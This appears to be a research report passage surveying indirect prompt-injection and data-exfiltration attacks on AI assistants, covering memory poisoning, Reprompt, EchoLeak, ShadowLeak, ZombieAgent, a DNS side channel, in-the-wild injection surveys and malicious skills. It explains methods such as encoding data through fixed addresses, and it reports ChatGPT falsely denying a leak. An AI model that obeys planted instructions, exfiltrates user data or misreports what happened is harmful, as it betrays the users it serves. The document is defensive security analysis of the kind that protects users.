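A model has very little to refuse here, because the user asked it to enter an address on this website. The caution that protected passwords at the fictitious bank may not help either, since logging in is often part of the task. On its own this is a plain leak, but it becomes a blended attack if the false field requires something the agent has to look up, such as the guest's employer.

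### From a single theft to continuing surveillance

The attacks on the bank and the booking page collect what is available in one session. If a planted instruction gets into the assistant's persistent memory, it can also affect later conversations, and the attacker can wait for the user to bring up the right subject.

Suppose a user has a 2% chance of mentioning a health problem in any one conversation, independently of the others. An attacker who can listen to one conversation has a 2% chance of hearing about it, but that rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, if the attacker can listen to 100.

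*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) describes how an attacker can use ChatGPT's memory to collect a user's personal information. The attacker first tricks the user into pasting in a long text, such as program code, with an instruction hidden inside it. Following this instruction, ChatGPT saves a particular detail, such as the user's age, to memory whenever it comes up. Perhaps a month later, the user pastes in another text with a hidden instruction, and ChatGPT passes on what it has saved by opening web addresses that the attacker prepared.

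The model's inferences help the attacker here too. As Schwartzman pointed out, someone who says that they finished school today, or expect to retire in five years, has more or less given their age, and the model can store it long before an attacker tries to retrieve it.

Schwartzman published videos in which GPT-4-era versions of ChatGPT gave away an age range and a postal code. The paper describes the month of watching only to explain how such an attack would work. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme judged the report "non applicable". MITRE, an organisation that helps catalogue software flaws, would not give it an entry because ChatGPT is a web application that customers don't control. A Japanese agency said it could do nothing because OpenAI's terms made users responsible for what they typed in. Schwartzman then made the problem public in June 2024.

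Rehberger's attack needed only one visit to a malicious web page. He disclosed it in September 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In his demonstration, a user of ChatGPT's Mac app opened a page containing an injection, which stored a memory. ChatGPT loaded that memory in every new conversation and followed it, sending the attacker each message the user typed and each reply, attached to a request for an invisible image. According to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), OpenAI had extended the memory feature to its free and paying users earlier that month.

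The two attacks would suit different attackers. Schwartzman's collects one chosen detail and sends nothing in between. SpAIware takes everything, including things the attacker would never have thought to ask about, but it has to contact the attacker's server continually, so a defender has more chances to notice it.

### What OpenAI changed

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced a check on web addresses to stop data from being sent out, but the check ran in the user's app instead of on OpenAI's servers. Only the web version had it at first, and the Mac and Android apps were still vulnerable when they came out later. OpenAI fixed the Mac app with an update in September 2024.

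The update did not stop web pages from writing to memory. Rehberger had reported that problem in May 2024, but OpenAI had closed his report as a matter of model safety, not security. Embrace The Red warned after the update that a website or document could still store arbitrary memories. An attacker who found another way to get data out could therefore spy on users again.

In 2025, Rehberger himself got round the address check and extracted past chats as well as memories. That November, The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company Tenable had found seven weaknesses that attackers could use to steal information from ChatGPT's memories and chat histories. OpenAI had fixed some of them by then.

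### Memory poisoning in 2026

In what Microsoft (2026) calls "AI memory poisoning", an outsider gets instructions or false facts into an assistant's memory, and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. Earlier experiments often gave the attacker more access than a stranger would have. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a July 2026 paper, some assumed direct access to the memory store or the user's account. Another experiment needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which wouldn't work on a system that removes duplicates.

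*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated email assistant that has persistent memory and serves invented users. The attacker can only send an email. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, it saves an instruction from the attacker's email to its memory. Later, when the user raises a sensitive subject (money, health, law, tax or identity), the assistant follows the instruction and emails the user's message to the attacker. One test message asks for help with a tax return and mentions an employer, a salary, a student loan and a charity.

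The attack was as dangerous after 100 harmless conversations as it was straight after the email. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials at that point, depending on how the assistant stored its memories, and in 5% when the assistant had no memory. Das and colleagues used a stricter test than the banking study, since every personal detail in the user's message had to reach the attacker. But they also assumed that the attacker knew the assistant's system prompt and memory software and used an automated search to improve the email before the final test.

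Where a saved memory sits in the context helps explain the result. An email arrives as tool output, which developers have built defences to treat as untrusted. The software later inserts saved memories into the system prompt, which models are trained to trust. A stranger's text that is saved to memory therefore moves from one of the least trusted parts of the context to the most trusted.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied a subtler kind of planted memory. It looks like a fact about the user, for instance that they always want their exported files uploaded to a certain address. Such a memory does harm only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. The researchers tested saving with 700 pairs of documents and attackers' goals, then tested retrieval and action in new conversations without the document.

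When a language model chose which memories to load, it chose the planted one for at least 90% of related requests but no more than 18% of unrelated ones. So the memory's design affects what kind of surveillance is possible. An assistant that loads every memory each time can follow a planted instruction to report everything, as ChatGPT did in SpAIware. One that retrieves memories by subject is better suited to an attacker waiting for a particular topic.

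Memories intended to steal data were among the harder ones to plant, while those promoting a product were among the easiest. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these aren't typical success rates, but they confirm that documents could still write to memory in commercial products almost two years after SpAIware.

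The problem is hard to remove because it comes from the same behaviour that makes memory useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents do better on long tasks when they readily save and retrieve memories, but that both behaviours give an attacker more openings. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark, also models an attacker who can only plant text in something the agent reads.

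Rehberger advises users to review their saved memories from time to time and delete any that seem suspicious. This works best when the assistant keeps a readable list. Das and colleagues note that some systems instead store memories in a searchable database that users can't inspect. Even in a readable list, a false preference can look just like a real one. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to record where each memory came from and whether the user confirmed it. Users could then at least see that a supposed preference came from a web page.

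### Reprompt

An attacker using memory has to wait for the user to say something. In the Reprompt attack, the attacker could question the assistant directly and choose each question after seeing the last answer. *Reprompt*, a report by the data security company Varonis, describes how this worked on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Underhill (2026) covered the disclosure on 14 January 2026 in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*.

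Copilot, like several other assistants, accepted a prompt as part of a web address, so a link could both open the site and submit a question. The attacker put instructions in such a link and sent it to the victim by email or any other channel. The link led to Microsoft's genuine site, so checking the domain would not have exposed the attack. When the victim clicked, Copilot ran the instructions in the victim's logged-in session as if the victim had typed them, and the attack continued even if the victim closed the tab.

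Copilot usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before opening it. But Varonis found that the protection against leaks covered only the initial request.

The instructions in the link also told Copilot to contact the attacker's server and follow any instructions in the reply. Each reply contained the next question, and Copilot sent its answer with its next request. In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot sent the user's name, then the time and their location, then what it had learned about them, and finally a summary of their last conversation.

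Varonis said the server could also adapt its questions, asking for something more sensitive if earlier answers showed that the victim worked in a particular industry. It didn't show this in its published demonstration, which uses a fixed series of questions. The software in the 2025 trial by Zhang and colleagues similarly chose its approach to a person turn by turn. But a person can lose interest or give a false name, whereas in the attack Varonis described, the assistant answers on the user's behalf and does neither.

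The first instruction contains an opening request and an order to follow the server's replies, so it does not reveal what the attacker will take. The other questions come from the server, and the attacker may not have written them yet when the victim clicks. Someone who examines the link can tell that it is suspicious, but not whether the attacker went on to ask for a city or a medical history. Monitoring software on the victim's computer can't tell either, because the later exchanges take place between Copilot and the server. An investigator would need a record of those exchanges to find out what the attacker took.

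Reprompt also combines direct and indirect injection. The first instruction arrives where the user's words normally go, so a model that treats only web pages and emails as untrusted would accept it. The later instructions come from a website, as in an indirect attack.

An attacker could take only data that Copilot could reach, though Varonis, which sells data protection, claims there was no limit to the amount or type. Varonis did not publish a success rate. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it was disclosed, and the flaw never affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version.

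In June 2026, however, Varonis reported a similar attack, SearchLeak, on Copilot Enterprise Search. It also starts with a prompt inside a link, but this assistant can search anything in the company's Microsoft 365 system that the employee who clicks the link is allowed to see.

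## How does the information reach the attacker?

Once the Lisbon traveller's employer and home address are in the assistant's context, the attacker still has to get them onto a computer he or she controls. The model can send them by calling a tool or opening a web page. The app that displays the model's replies can send them by loading an image, and the user can send them by clicking a link. They can also leave through the environment where the model runs code, which may have a connection that nobody meant to carry data. Each of these exfiltration channels needs its own control, and a product that has closed one may still have another open.

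Most of these attacks exploit the fact that a web address can contain more than the location of a page. The address of a search results page, for example, usually includes the query. The server that receives a request for a page can record the whole address, so if the address contains the name of the traveller's employer, the server's owner can read it there, whatever the server sends back.

### Images that load by themselves

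Many assistants write their replies in Markdown, a simple notation that can include a picture by giving its web address. The user's app fetches the picture as soon as the reply appears. If a hijacked model writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains the name of the user's employer, the app sends that name to the attacker when it requests the image. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the picture can be invisible, as it was in Rehberger's SpAIware attack.

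Rehberger reported this weakness in Bing Chat to Microsoft in 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it. Fixes for Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT followed, but the weakness is still one of the most common security flaws in AI applications. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a 2024 test in which X's iOS app loaded an image from an outside server and sent that server the user's earlier conversation with Grok.

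An app can close this channel by refusing to load images from servers the vendor hasn't approved. If the model writes any other address, the app sends no request to it. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the security company Radware on a later attack, gives OpenAI's address check as an example. It warns that such limits aren't foolproof, though they leave an attacker far fewer places to send the data.

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by retrieving company mail and documents and adding them to the context. The attacker only had to send one email. The attack could take any data in Copilot's context and did not depend on specific user behavior, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that it evaded several protections, including Microsoft's classifier for injected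 instructions and the feature that removes links from replies. Radware groups it with attacks completed when the user's interface displays something the attacker controls, such as an image.

Aim's researchers objected to the design itself, saying that an outsider's email should never have been able to interact with privileged company data. They also called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, meaning one that doesn't require the victim to click anything, although images had been carrying data out of chatbots without a click since 2023. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and says Microsoft fixed the flaw without customers having to act.

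### Links that the user opens

The model can also put the data in the address of a link and leave the user to open it. At the end of the 2023 demonstration, Bing Chat tried to get its user to open a link. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, says he has seen similar data theft in a dozen products. He calls the conditions for it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

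The attacker now needs the user to click a link, so the chance of a leak depends partly on how likely the user is to click. With a trip planner, a click may be quite likely, because someone who has asked for places to stay expects a list of links and will probably open several.

The app can remove links to unapproved sites, or show the full address and ask the user before opening it. Removing links protects the user more reliably, but a trip planner that can't link to a hotel isn't very useful. Asking works only if the user notices private information in a long address, and the model can encode that information so that few people would recognise it.

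A click on a link can also start an attack, as Varonis showed with Reprompt. The victim received the dangerous link before the conversation began, so checking the links in the assistant's replies would not have stopped the attack.

### Requests that the model makes

An assistant with browsing can complete the transfer without the app or the user. The model uses its browsing tool to open a web address containing the data, and the vendor's servers send the request.

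Radware demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack it named ShadowLeak, which targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to 30 minutes, then writes a report. The user had connected a Gmail account and asked for research on that day's emails. One email, from the attacker, contained instructions to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the inbox, then open a URL containing both. The agent did so without asking the user or displaying anything. This was a blended attack because the agent had to search for the information.

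Radware's researchers needed several attempts because, although they found it fairly easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, it was much harder to get it to open a suspicious address. At one stage the agent opened the address but left out the personal details. Radware reports that the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. It also found that checking outgoing requests for recognisable personal data offers little protection, because the model can rewrite the data before the check runs.

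When an employee's browser loads an image, the employer's security software can inspect the request. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's software could not inspect it. Radware also found no limit on the agent's destinations comparable to the limits on images.

A password leak in Microsoft's Copilot, disclosed in August 2026, used the same channel. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that contained a prompt, like the one in Reprompt. Normally, the user would have to press Enter to run the prompt, but an undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run it immediately. Copilot searched the victim's connected accounts, added what it found to a web address, and opened that address as if to summarise the page. In one test, it retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. As with Reprompt, closing the tab did not stop the attack.

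The CoSnitch flaw was in Copilot Personal, the consumer product, although Varonis introduces CoSnitch as an attack that takes data from enterprises. Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026) notes that Varonis does not claim the same mechanism worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product. SearchLeak did affect the business product, and Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the data the attack could take.

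Grok, xAI's assistant, had a similar leak that didn't need a malicious link to start it. In Adversa AI's demonstration, *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the user asked Grok to summarise a web page containing instructions hidden from input scanning. Grok collected the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all the prompts from the conversation, then opened a web address containing this data without warning the user or asking for confirmation. The title refers to "chat histories", but the report describes the theft of prompts only from the current conversation.

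xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August 2026, and there appears to be no public report of a fix since then.

Adversa also used its technique on Google's Gemini and got it to produce content it normally refuses. But Adversa told The Register that the leak failed because Gemini's environment for running Python programs cannot reach outside websites (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, 2026).

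To close this channel, the software around the model has to control where requests go. It can allow only approved destinations, or it can ask the user before each transfer. ChatGPT asks when a custom chatbot tries to use an outside service, and shows both the destination and the data. Adversa recommends showing the actual values to be sent, since a user can't judge a request from a placeholder. It also recommends blocking requests to new destinations when nobody is available to approve them. The same controls can apply to email, with approved recipients in place of approved websites.

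These controls are awkward for an agent whose job is to explore the web. A person planning a trip doesn't want to approve every hotel's website, and the deployer can't list them all beforehand. A less intrusive rule lets the model open any address it has already been given, but not write new ones.

### What a fixed list of addresses can carry

OpenAI introduced a rule of this kind for ChatGPT. The model could open an address only as it had received it, with nothing added. The rule looks sufficient, because an attacker who doesn't know where the user works can't put the employer's name in an address beforehand.

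Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how an attacker could get round a rule against ChatGPT altering web addresses. The attacker's email supplied 37 addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT found the information in the user's accounts and spelled it out by opening the matching addresses one after another. The attacker learned the information by seeing which addresses ChatGPT opened.

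If the model can open any one of N fixed addresses, each request can distinguish between N possibilities, so it carries

log₂(N) bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A request to one of 37 addresses carries log₂(37), or about 5.2, bits. Sending a 16-digit number, such as a payment card number, takes 16 requests if each address stands for one character.

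A more efficient code would need only 11 requests. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers, so identifying one takes log₂(10¹⁶), or about 53.2 bits. Each request carries about 5.2 bits, so ten requests would fall just short. The simple method takes 16 because it never uses the addresses for letters when sending digits.

| Fixed addresses available | Bits per request | Fewest requests for a 16-digit number |
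|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 54 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6 |

Shortening the list therefore slows the leak much less than one might expect. Two addresses can still carry the whole number if the model opens them often enough. Even a single address can carry one bit, such as whether the user has mentioned a pregnancy, because the model can either open it or not. Lengthening the list doesn't help the attacker much either, because doubling the bits per request requires squaring the number of addresses, from 37 to 1,369.

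The ban on new addresses still helps, because without it a single request could carry a 500-character message. With 37 addresses and one character per request, the same message takes 500 requests, which are easier to notice in a log and give the model more chances to make a mistake or stop. Limiting the number of requests would also limit how much can leak. Ten requests with 37 addresses carry at most 52 bits, slightly less than a card number requires, but they could still spell out the name of someone's employer, such as "Tesco".

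The attacker also has to put the characters in order, since requests may not arrive in the order the model made them. Radware solved this with a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. Covering 26 letters and ten digits at ten positions takes 360 addresses.

To end the leak, the vendor has to stop private data from influencing which address the model opens, or stop the attacker from seeing which one it opens. OpenAI's later fix took the second approach. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links from emails unless the links were well known. An attacker can still send a list of addresses, but learns nothing if ChatGPT won't open them.

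Radware's attack began when the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and it could also begin with a shared file. The file version could continue across conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT from using memory after it had used a connected service in the same chat. It had also stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses directly from memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connected service. The file therefore planted one memory that made ChatGPT return to the attacker's email whenever the user wrote something, and another that made it save any sensitive information the user shared.

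The same channel could help the attack spread. ChatGPT could send the attacker email addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server could then send the malicious email to those addresses.

### A side channel in the execution environment

ChatGPT can also write and run Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could still leave the container, because programs that couldn't contact a website could look up its name.

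The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. If the nearest DNS server doesn't know the answer, it passes the query on to a server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner can run. A program can put data at the front of a name and look that name up. The domain's owner then receives the data in the query, even though the program never connects to a website. This is a side channel, a route that carries information but was designed for something else.

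The attack began when the user pasted a malicious prompt into ChatGPT. Check Point suggests an attacker could advertise such a prompt online as a way to work faster or unlock paid features. The attacker could also put the instructions in a custom chatbot, so the user would only have to open it and start talking. After that, every message could leak, either in the user's own words or as a summary.

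For its demonstration, Check Point built a custom chatbot that acted as a personal doctor. The user described some symptoms, uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, and asked for an interpretation. The attacker's server received the name and the chatbot's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not and that the file was in a secure internal location.

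According to Check Point, the model worked from the assumption that the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookup as an external transfer. If so, ChatGPT's answer described how the system was supposed to work, and the model had no reliable way to detect what had actually left the container. Copilot similarly told Varonis that prompts could not run automatically, but its explanation named the setting that made them do so. Because an assistant's denial is very weak evidence, a user who suspects a leak needs a record of network traffic.

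Using a model also makes a slow channel more useful to an attacker. An attacker who wants to know what is wrong with a patient doesn't need the whole laboratory report if the model can reduce it to a name and a diagnosis. The capacity calculation gives the time needed to send a particular text, but the model can produce a much shorter text that contains what the attacker wants.

The side channel would also have been useful to a dishonest deployer. OpenAI officially doesn't let people who publish custom chatbots read users' conversations, so they would need an exfiltration channel to collect what users say.

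DNS replies could also carry data into the container, and Check Point used DNS to send commands there and receive the results. Those commands ran outside the normal conversation, so the model's safety checks did not apply to them.

An approval dialog for web requests can't block this channel, because the channel doesn't use web requests. The operator has to block outside name lookups from the container, or allow them only for approved names. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix in February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

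### How long the channels stayed open

The table lists when each vendor learned of the problem and when they fixed it. The "user's part" is what the victim had to do for the demonstrated attack to work.

| Attack | Product | Channel | User's part | Vendor told | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Content loaded by the interface | No click | January 2025 | May 2025 |
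| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Model's web request | Ask for research on emails | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT with connected services | Model's requests to fixed addresses | Ask for help with Gmail, or share a file | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Check Point's side channel | ChatGPT's code container | DNS lookups | Paste a prompt or use a custom chatbot | Date not published | 20 February 2026 |
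| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Model's web request | Click a link | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| Grok leak | Grok web chat | Model's web request | Ask for a page summary | 3 June 2026 | No fix reported |

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in about seven weeks, but Radware reported ZombieAgent less than two months after that fix. Of the flaws with a known repair time, CoSnitch took the longest to fix, at about eight months, although Xakep reports that Microsoft introduced its first protective measures in February 2026. These repair times start when the vendor learned of each flaw, so users may have been exposed for longer.

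Aim Security, Radware, Check Point, Varonis and Adversa all sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to make the attacks seem serious. Adversa says in its report that its own platform blocks the attack it describes. The fixes by Microsoft and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaws in their products were real, and Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug reports, reproduced ZombieAgent before forwarding the report to OpenAI. The evidence for the Grok leak is weaker because xAI has acknowledged the report but has not publicly confirmed the flaw. Radware's claims of 100% success are harder to judge than whether the flaws exist, because Radware chose the test conditions and did not publish the number of trials.

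## Have such attacks been used against real people?

Researchers who attack an assistant they set up themselves can prove that data theft is possible, but not that it has happened outside their tests. Malicious instructions on a live web page or in a published add-on show that someone has tried it, or was at least testing whether it would work. Confirming a theft requires tracing a real victim's data through the assistant to an attacker.

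As of November 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a planted web page or email turning an assistant against its user. The attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok described earlier were all demonstrations. There is now plenty of evidence of attempts, but most aim at something other than users' data. In one well-documented theft, an attacker used the victims' own AI tools to look for secrets.

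### Injections on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on public web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection.

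The genuine injections included pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, promotion of the site's own business and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number aimed to steal data. Google's example of these was a site author's experiment, and Google saw little sign of attackers using the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Google also reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no totals, so there could have been dozens or thousands.

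Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published its own survey in March. It listed 12 cases, drawn from data collected by the company's security systems. Besides these, it described a page advertising a scam, which contained 24 injections meant to get the page past an automated ad reviewer. Unit 42 says attackers are already using indirect injection, but it examined what the injections were meant to do, not whether they worked. It knew of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer in actual use.

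The survey gives no figure for attempts to obtain users' data. Its chart has no category for leaks of sensitive information, so they can only be part of the 24.8% labelled "others". The only such attempt it describes used text in the footer of a personal website to try to get a company's contact data.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, including instructions for a model to reveal its context. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, checked the matches, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Those in Common Crawl were on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight pages in a million.

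Site operators planted about 80% of the Common Crawl injections themselves, often to detect AI systems or protect their content from them. The ten templates found on the most pages account for nearly three quarters of the injections in the study. They include instructions to output random numbers, write a story or recommend a website, and none contains a request for information about the user.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, describes a smaller collection. One of the ten injections was a request for a secret API key, a credential that lets a program use an online service. But it also mentioned a "flag", the hidden token that players look for in hacking competitions, so it may have been part of a game.

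| Survey | Where it looked | Injections reported | Common aims | Attempts to obtain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl, several monthly snapshots | No total | Pranks, promotion, deterring AI systems | "A small number" |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | 12 cases and the scam page, no total | Irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) | One case, no share given |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two search engines | 15,387 | Protecting content, detecting AI systems, managing reputation | None in the ten most widespread templates |
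| Sewani | Live pages flagged by Forcepoint | 10 | Fraud, disruption, promotion | One, for an API key |

Unit 42 and Sewani describe the same site, which had instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had also found sites designed to make agents send cryptocurrency. If an agent can make payments, an attacker has less reason to steal personal details and then look for a way to profit from them.

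Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that templates shared between sites pointed to organised tooling. That is possible, but people also copy popular jokes, and an instruction to output random numbers looks more like a joke or a way to annoy crawlers than a criminal product.

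These surveys are much better at finding crude injections than subtle ones. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for known phrases, such as instructions to ignore earlier instructions. The VortexPIA attack relies on a false memory and doesn't need such a phrase. Khodayari and colleagues reported that 99% of the injections they found tried to override the model's task directly, but a search for override phrases would probably find mostly overrides.

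The surveys also miss whatever attackers send privately. Common Crawl doesn't include inboxes, calendars, shared documents or most social media. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both began with an email to the victim, so no search of the public web would have found them.

### Tools for sale

In July 2026, *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, described criminals developing and advertising tools that generate injections. The tools produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for an AI agent. Proofpoint found the tools on closed forums, where subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

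Unlike most injections on the public web, the examples Proofpoint published are attempts to steal data. A calendar invitation contained instructions for the agent to upload data to a location the attacker controlled and then delete the instructions. The invitation appeared in the victim's calendar even if the victim never accepted it. In an advertisement, the text description of an image contained hidden instructions to steal passwords from local files. A PDF contained an instruction to email out all spreadsheets, although Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read that part of the file.

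These tools are evidence of intent. Proofpoint called the techniques experimental and had not seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) likewise says that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

Criminals are talking more about topics related to these attacks. The security company Bitsight studied 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%. That figure combines all three topics, and much of the activity Bitsight describes involves criminals using agents to attack other systems, which doesn't require hijacking a victim's assistant. One seller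 offered an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys.

### Malicious skills

An attacker can also publish the instructions as an add-on for users to install. One such add-on is a skill, a package of written instructions for doing a task, often with scripts for the agent to run. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, distinguishes attacks that use the scripts from attacks that use the instructions.

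This section covers only attacks that work through instructions to the model. A script that copies a password file to an attacker's server works just as well on a computer without a language model. It takes what it finds on the disk, and antivirus software can look for its code. A skill that tells the model to find out where the user lives can have it search, infer or ask, and needs no malicious code. Protecting the model from manipulation would help against such a skill but not against the script.

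Most known malicious skills spread ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 of them from public ClawHub repositories and found that 607 (86.3%) told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. It attributes this pattern to a few large campaigns. In another campaign, FakeGit, more than 800 fraudulent repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub posed as AI skills or tool servers to spread malware, according to Help Net Security. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports an increase in malicious AI toolsets, citing the security company ESET. This increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that blended attacks are increasing.

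*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found 18 skills whose instructions told the agent to send information from its context to an outside recipient, compared with 89 whose scripts transmitted data themselves. But these skills matched patterns of vulnerability, so some may be harmless. The study's example of a script that transmits data looks like a monitoring alert that reports a computer's name.

The closest match to an assistant spying on its user is "conversation surveillance", a type of malicious skill reported in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026). It intercepts every message the user writes, which could be done either by an instruction to the model or by a script that copies the messages. The paper confirmed 82 skills with a harmless description and a hidden malicious purpose, and the largest group was malicious installers, with 34 skills. Finding a skill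 on a registry doesn't show that anyone installed it.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a campaign called ClawHavoc harvested API keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data. Ordinary password-stealing malware takes the same data, so this doesn't show that a model did the collecting. There seems to be no documented case of a published custom chatbot secretly instructed to draw personal details out of its users, although Zhan and colleagues needed little more than a system prompt to do this in their trial.

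### The Nx theft

In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for software developers. According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, the malware copied some credentials directly from victims' computers. It also looked for command-line AI tools (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and instructed any it found to list files that might be worth stealing. It then uploaded the stolen data to public repositories it created in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

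The attack exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, but the AI search contributed little. About half the victims had one of the AI tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The attacker reworded the instruction during the campaign, but a version that claimed to be part of an authorised security test led to refusals.

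The AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 different valid secrets in the 20,000 files stolen this way, while the first phase of the attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets in total.

Attackers have used people's AI tools against them, and real victims lost data. But the Nx attack differed from the one on the Lisbon traveller. The Nx attacker already had a program running on each victim's computer and could give the AI tool orders directly, without planting text in something it would read. The model found the files, but the malware sent them. Most of the secrets in those files mattered because they gave access to AI and cloud services, not because they revealed anything about a person.

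### What the lack of cases means

Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations affected by the Nx theft, and the vast majority said they hadn't known they were affected, even though the attacker had put the stolen data on public pages where researchers could collect and count it. If the malware had sent the files to a private server, anyone looking would have found much less.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that stolen data can leave through the same network channels that an agent uses for its normal work, which could make an attack even harder to notice. It cites a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which a skill copied out a complete codebase in four interactions with the user and left the audit log empty. When the request carrying the stolen data comes from the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak, only the vendor has a full record, so outsiders have little way to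 check a statement that nobody exploited the flaw.

Victims of elicitation may not notice anything to report. Someone who told a travel assistant where they work did so willingly, and the question made sense at the time. If a convincing fraudulent email arrives three months later, they are unlikely to connect it to that conversation.

The other explanation is that criminals have easier ways to make money. Proofpoint speculates that they have too little reason to change their methods while attacks on people still work so well. Google similarly says that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that indirect injection used to seem exotic, difficult and unreliable.

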